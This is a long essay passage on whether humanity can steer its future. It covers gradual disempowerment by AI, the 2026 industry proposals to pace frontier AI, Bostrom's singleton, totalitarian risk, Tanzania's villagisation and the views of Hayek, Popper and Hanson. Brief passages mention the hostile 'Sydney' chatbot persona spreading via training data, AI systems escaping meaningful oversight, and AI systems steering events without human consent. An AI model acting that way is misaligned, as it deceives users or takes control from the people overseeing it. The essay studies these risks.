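The argument about culture starts from the view that ideas compete to spread. An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually had limited success, because a community that starves or loses its wars can't pass on its beliefs. AI systems could sustain such an idea without healthy human believers.

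A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train their chatbots not to behave that way. The case is evidence that machines can pass on behaviour nobody chose, but also that people can notice and correct it.

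States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this is an important reason governments built schools and extended political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either, and AI might also help it influence what its citizens believed.

Oil-rich states are a partial test of this claim. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil and gas, tax their citizens very little, and give them generous benefits but few political rights. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it hasn't faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

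### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the weak assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, riots or a change of government, any of which might interrupt the building of data centres. Such a crisis wouldn't necessarily give people back their influence, but it would make the process much less smooth.

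Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had raised another objection a few months earlier in *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay with Owen Cotton-Barratt. They consider whether competition between AI businesses could permanently squeeze out deliberate steering. They think it might not, because the businesses would presumably have owners, who could eventually see what was happening and agree to stop it. They add that this might fail if too many AI systems escaped meaningful oversight.

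The owners' agreement would be hard to sustain because each owner could gain by breaking it. Every crew in the fishery example already knows that overfishing is ruining the fishery, so an honest AI adviser that said so would tell them nothing new. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its developer intends wouldn't be enough to keep humanity in control.

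The case made by Kulveit and colleagues seems strongest for the influence people have because they are needed, since it is hard to see how that could survive if machines did nearly everything better and more cheaply. It is weaker on whether the loss would be permanent. Retired people do little paid work but still have considerable political power because they vote. If voters kept real power over governments throughout the change, they could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting has depended on governments needing the voters.

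### Six ways AI could affect steering

AI could also help people to gain control they have never had. *On the emergence of history's reins* lists six ways in which it matters for a "Choice Transition", the shift to a world where deliberate steering governs which new forces emerge:

1. Foresight. AI could help people understand where their policies lead and find plans that work.
2. Coordination. AI assistants could negotiate on people's behalf and bring back agreements for approval. Two governments could give their secrets to AI negotiators and delete the negotiators afterwards, and AI inspectors could check a site without revealing anything else about it.
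3. New decision-makers. AI systems might do the steering themselves, with or without human consent, or a company might become a blend of human judgement and machine planning.
4. Concentration of power. Elites who don't need workers have less reason to share power with them, and a small group with AI could manage a large territory without deputies it couldn't trust.
5. Harsher competition. Companies today can afford some principles that cost them money, partly because their rivals can't expand overnight and also employ people with consciences. AI businesses might have neither limit.
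6. Speed. If AI automates research, all of this could happen before people have had time to adjust.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas set out three conditions for control, and better foresight and coordination would help with two of them. The third is caring about long-term consequences, and it isn't obvious that better tools would make people care more. Concentrated power might make agreement easier because fewer people would have to agree, but it would also leave most people without control.

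Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a Choice Transition is very likely at some point, though not necessarily one that humans lead. They hope a broad coalition will manage it before anyone can seize control alone. They doubt this is feasible today but think it may become so in time.

### Why Assadi thinks AI might let humanity choose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi warns against relying too heavily on the past. For most of history, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global problems. Stone Age people's inability to choose between farming and foraging is therefore weak evidence about what people with advanced AI could choose.

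Assadi's main reason for hope is that AI systems with stable goals could keep a civilisation's values from drifting. He counts this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans once chose the systems' goals. That is a generous use of "humanity", since the group could be small and everyone born later would have to live with its choice.

AI might also make it easier for rivals to reach agreements. Assistants could work through very complicated deals without getting angry. New cryptographic methods might let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing any others. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show each other their code, so that each could verify that the other would keep its promises.

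Assadi doubts this last idea. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read than our brains are for us.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2026, AI companies tried to hold back a technology that gives an advantage to whoever develops it fastest. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. The signatories, whose letter thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described a collective action problem in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

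In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within 48 hours. Governments were less supportive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development.

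OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month and later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. He proposed that the law require every leading company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

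Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He also says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, humanity lacks control over whether AI goes ahead, but a pause could be undesirable even if people were able to carry it out. His reasons against a pause are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. The first reason would be much weaker if every country could be held to the same pause.

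### What one company can do

The day after Amodei's announcement, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small at least partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

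The waiting periods look more effective. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait as AI research speeds up would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay it by about two months and delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

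Even if the leading AI company stopped all its research, it could delay the first dangerous model only until its nearest rival caught up. If the rival is eight weeks behind and keeps to its own schedule, the delay is at most eight weeks, however long the leader waits. If both wait a year, the delay is a year. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so any one of them acting alone could usually delay the model by a few months at most.

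The limit is looser if rivals learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If this is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, and the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily losing its lead.

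It is also hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

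### What companies and states might do together

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company's leaders would prefer not to build superintelligence if it meant giving up humanity's "control over its own future". They asked other developers to make the same commitment. The wording implies that humanity already has this control, but the proposal makes more sense as an attempt to gain some, since one company's promise does not stop the others.

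OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

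Governments would face a similar problem with each other. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building might be able to tell the difference, but companies have secrets to protect. Mother Jones reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their report because it could have helped competitors.

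The New Indian Express also describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of two countries in an AI race. Depending on how much each side expects to gain by winning and lose in a catastrophe, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other won't. The more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement. So a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins has less reason to accept an agreement, and if his rival believes it too, a promise to pause becomes harder to trust.

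In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't set the pace, and that regulation can change what the market rewards. Amodei partly agrees, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei notes that even after Trump's refusal in September, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Neither measure slows AI development, but a later agreement to slow it would need both a way for rivals to talk and inspectors they could trust.

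## Whether more control would be better

People who want to slow AI assume that humanity should have more control over how technology shapes its future. Whether that is true depends on what would happen if nobody directed events, and on how the people who gained control would use it.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution and progress will go well because they have so far. The good record might be luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, people would still find themselves on one of the others, with a history of unbroken success. Even if past progress was not luck, future competition might favour something different, such as the unconscious software workers in one of his scenarios.

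Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from appearing, but he thinks this would fail. Error-checking might prevent random copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn and mix with others, and preventing that would require a society that never changed. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and make thousands of copies of themselves. The second remedy is to change what competition rewards, for instance through taxes and subsidies, so that minds that enjoy their lives can compete.

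Bostrom doubts that a free market would secure a joyful future, even though people who value one could pay for it. The most productive minds might rob the others or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and values could drift over the generations. A joyful far future is also a public good, so everyone who wants it can leave someone else to pay for it.

The policy would have to cover everyone, so Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. Without one, a country that expected its rivals to pull ahead might abandon the policy before it had lost anything. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that a singleton could both prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton need not be a world government. A moral code could be one if it required followers to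 favour each other, because once enough people had joined, everyone else would lose by staying out. Some world governments would not qualify, because independent space colonies might be able to defy them.

Bostrom's case for more control is conditional on undirected evolution leading somewhere terrible, and he doesn't claim that it will. He predicts that a singleton will probably form eventually, but says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He also warns that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

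### If a world government went bad

When one country adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, and its people can emigrate or copy their neighbours. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* similarly objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against one.

Suppose that any government has a 2 per cent chance per century of becoming a tyranny. Among 200 independent countries, about four would become tyrannies each century, leaving 196 others to shelter refugees and show that life could be different. A single world government would have an 18 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a thousand years, and there would be no countries outside it.

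The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government might never end. In *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived or became milder. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan thinks the weak point of such regimes is succession, because they need new leaders who still believe in the system. A regime with rivals must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not have to take this risk.

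North Korea gives this some support. Its ruling family has passed on power twice while keeping most people ignorant of life abroad, and the country has fallen far behind South Korea. A world government could isolate people in the same way, and there would be no other country to compare it with.

Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2008, estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a very rough figure of below 1 per cent. The two estimates are compatible if the lower one covers only this century, because 5 per cent over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century. But neither shows whether a world government would be worth the risk. If a ruinous evolutionary future would be as bad as permanent tyranny, a world government that cut the chance of that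 future from 20 per cent to 5 would be worth having only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 15 percentage points.

Caplan fears any technology that solves the problem of succession. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists life extension among the technologies that might let humanity choose its future, because leaders who didn't age could stay in office and values would not change with each generation. Life extension could also keep a dictator in power, so some of what would help humanity keep control of its future would also prolong bad control.

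Huemer (2020) describes the opposite danger, that freedom itself becomes an existential risk if technology lets one person kill millions. Free societies tend to have more crime, but they could tolerate it while individual criminals could do only limited damage. Someone who rejects a world government because of Caplan's argument still needs an answer to this danger.

### Planned villages in Tanzania

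People with good intentions might also use their power badly. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), traces many of the worst state disasters since the late nineteenth century to a combination of faith that experts can redesign society scientifically, a government that uses its power without restraint to do so, and a society too weak to resist.

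One of Scott's main cases is Tanzania. Between 1973 and 1976 the government set out to move at least 5 million people into planned villages, according to Summarist's *Compulsory Villagization in Tanzania*. The government mainly wanted to improve their lives, since it is easier to provide schools and clinics for people who live close together. President Julius Nyerere had hoped they would move voluntarily, but too few did, and officials began to force them.

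Many of the new villages stood in rows along roads, sometimes far from good soil or water. Farmers who had known which crops suited which piece of land could no longer use much of that knowledge, so they were somewhat like the explorers who starved in Panama. Harvests fell and the country had to import grain, though drought was partly to blame. The blog post *James Scott* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Scott says the plans were not really scientific. Officials had a picture of modern farming, with tractors and large fields of a single crop, and evidence against it hardly changed their minds.

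The policy did achieve some of its political aims. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, compared Tanzanians whose exposure to it differed because of their age and where they lived. Decades later, the more exposed groups identified more strongly with the nation, were more likely to marry across ethnic lines, and regarded the state as more legitimate. Carlitz and colleagues think the most likely cause is what the schools taught. The policy also lowered people's demands for democratic accountability, which is worrying if such demands are what prevents another bad plan.

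Scott thinks utopian hopes go wrong when rulers have no commitment to democracy or civil rights, but he doesn't oppose all ambitious plans. The smallpox campaign was also enormous, but William Foege was able to try a different method when he ran short of vaccine, and the campaign adopted it because it worked.

### Order that nobody designed

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the best known of these economists, used tin as an example in a 1945 essay. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though most have no idea why. No planner could collect everything each manufacturer knows about his own needs, but the price leads them to act almost as if a planner had.

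Hayek called this kind of pattern a spontaneous order. He liked to quote the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson thought that people rarely follow any one schemer's plan, and that they act as blindly toward the future in enlightened ages as in any other.

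This is close to Assadi's account of how farming spread, but Hayek drew a more cheerful conclusion. Languages and much of English common law grew up without a designer, and they work well. But overfishing and factory farms are also the result of human action without human design, and prices don't signal harms that nobody has to pay for. The price of a refrigerator in 1970 did not include the damage to the ozone layer. Hayek gives good reasons to expect a central planner to do badly, but much weaker ones to expect things to go well without a plan.

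### Repairs that people can undo

Assadi warns that anyone who tries to stop value erosion should consider which other risks the attempt might increase. For this reason he suggests that treaties may be more promising than a world government. States can leave a treaty, which weakens good treaties but also lets states escape one that turns out to be harmful.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper recommended piecemeal reform as a middle course, and contrasted it with utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint of the ideal society. A piecemeal reformer picks an evil that most people recognise, such as hunger or unemployment, and changes one institution. She compares the result with what she expected, then keeps, adjusts or reverses the change. Someone who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly in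 Popper's way. Its members started with modest cuts, tightened them several times, and later restricted the HFCs that had replaced CFCs.

Piecemeal reform works less well against a danger that could end civilisation before anyone has compared a reform's results with expectations. It also doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because if each reform makes a country a little less competitive, its rivals gain each time.

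Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025), proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, so that people could drop one that had gone wrong. But a strong enough institution could ignore its expiry date, and a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its rule. An institution weak enough for others to dissolve might be too weak to control evolution as Bostrom wants.

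### Hanson's river

Robin Hanson doubts that humanity could carry out most grand plans anyway. *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, his entry in a 2014 FQXi essay contest, compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night. Wishing for another river won't help her, and neither will heading for the nicest spot ahead if she can't reach it. She should look hard at what is coming, work out which places she can reach, and swim a little to the side to avoid rocks. Hanson argues that humanity's first job is likewise to see as clearly as possible what will happen if it does nothing.

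This advice allows for more control than the essay's title suggests. Only a metre may separate the swimmer from the rock, so steering slightly could decide whether she lives. But Hanson also says that seeing the rock is the hard part and deciding which way to swim is easy. That is true of one swimmer, but governments have seen global warming coming for decades and emissions are still close to their record high.

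Hanson supports his view by claiming that today's world would be almost the same if people in the distant past had "done nothing to try to influence it". His claim is only about deliberate influence. If the first farmers had remained foragers, today's world would be unrecognisable, but they weren't trying to create it.

Nobody can rerun history to test Hanson's claim, but it helps to ask how many people tried to control the future. In the distant past, probably very few did. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that hunter-gatherers didn't know how big the world was. If hardly anyone tried, the world would be much the same without their attempts, even if such attempts usually worked. So Hanson's claim could be true, and we could still learn little from it about what people could do if they made a serious effort.

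How long the effects of an attempt last also matters. If a deliberate change loses half its effect every 50 years, less than a thousandth of it is left after 500. But some changes last because each generation teaches them to the next. More than half of all people are Christians or Muslims, and both religions began with small groups who set out to convert others. Without those groups, other faiths might have spread and supported similar laws and family structures, much as different songs reached the top in different worlds of the Music Lab experiment. Hanson's claim therefore seems plausible for broad features of the world, such as farming and machinery, but doubtful for religion and law.

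Hanson has since become more ambitious. He worries about cultural drift, meaning that cultures now change in harmful ways because they face too little competition to weed out bad customs. *The End of Culture* proposes to replace accidental selection with "deliberate steering". People would need to learn how to manage cultures, find more competent forms of government, and care more about whether their societies survive and spread. He admits that none of these is easy, and in October 2026 he was still writing about ways to direct cultural change.

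Bostrom wants control to protect things that competition might eliminate, while Hanson now wants almost the reverse, which is to bring people's values closer to what competition would reward. Even people who agreed that humanity should steer its future might therefore try to steer it in opposite directions.

### Fatalism and overconfidence

Beliefs about control might change what people do. Critics of John Gray complain that denying humanity's control gives people an excuse to do nothing. A reader made a similar objection to Ashworth's *Humanity Does Not Steer But Should Enjoy the Ride*, arguing that people take part in history and don't just watch it, so their choices alter the outcome.

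Ancient philosophers discussed a similar puzzle called the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that you might be fated to recover because you call the doctor. In the same way, humanity's lack of control doesn't make each person's efforts useless. Viktor Zhdanov didn't control the world's health policy, but his proposal helped to end smallpox.

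People might become passive even though the argument for passivity is bad, but there is little evidence that they do. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. Later attempts to repeat such results have mostly failed, and the passage was about individuals rather than humanity as a whole.

The harm from overconfidence is easier to see. Tanzania's planners were sure they knew what modern farming required. Pelopidas argues that governments that credit their own skill for every narrow escape will take greater risks next time. Caplan concludes from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and that countries which did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich. This goes too far as general advice, because South Korea grew rich while its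 government intervened heavily, and doing nothing about smallpox would have let millions of people die. But the damage depends on who is mistaken, because a president who overrates humanity's control can uproot millions of people, while a voter who underrates it may only fail to sign a petition.

Tom Murphy thinks competition has set humanity's course since people first used fire, yet he rejects fatalism. In his essay for Resilience, he accepts that this view partly frees people from blame, but says that the facts don't require resignation. He is right that humanity may never have controlled its course, but that doesn't prove it can't learn to. Until 1977, people had never eradicated a human disease. Still, a long record of failure is some evidence of future failure unless something relevant has changed. Murphy puts his hope in understanding, because people can now see the danger ahead, but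 the crews in the fishery example could see it too. A new way to make and enforce agreements would be a better reason to expect a different result.
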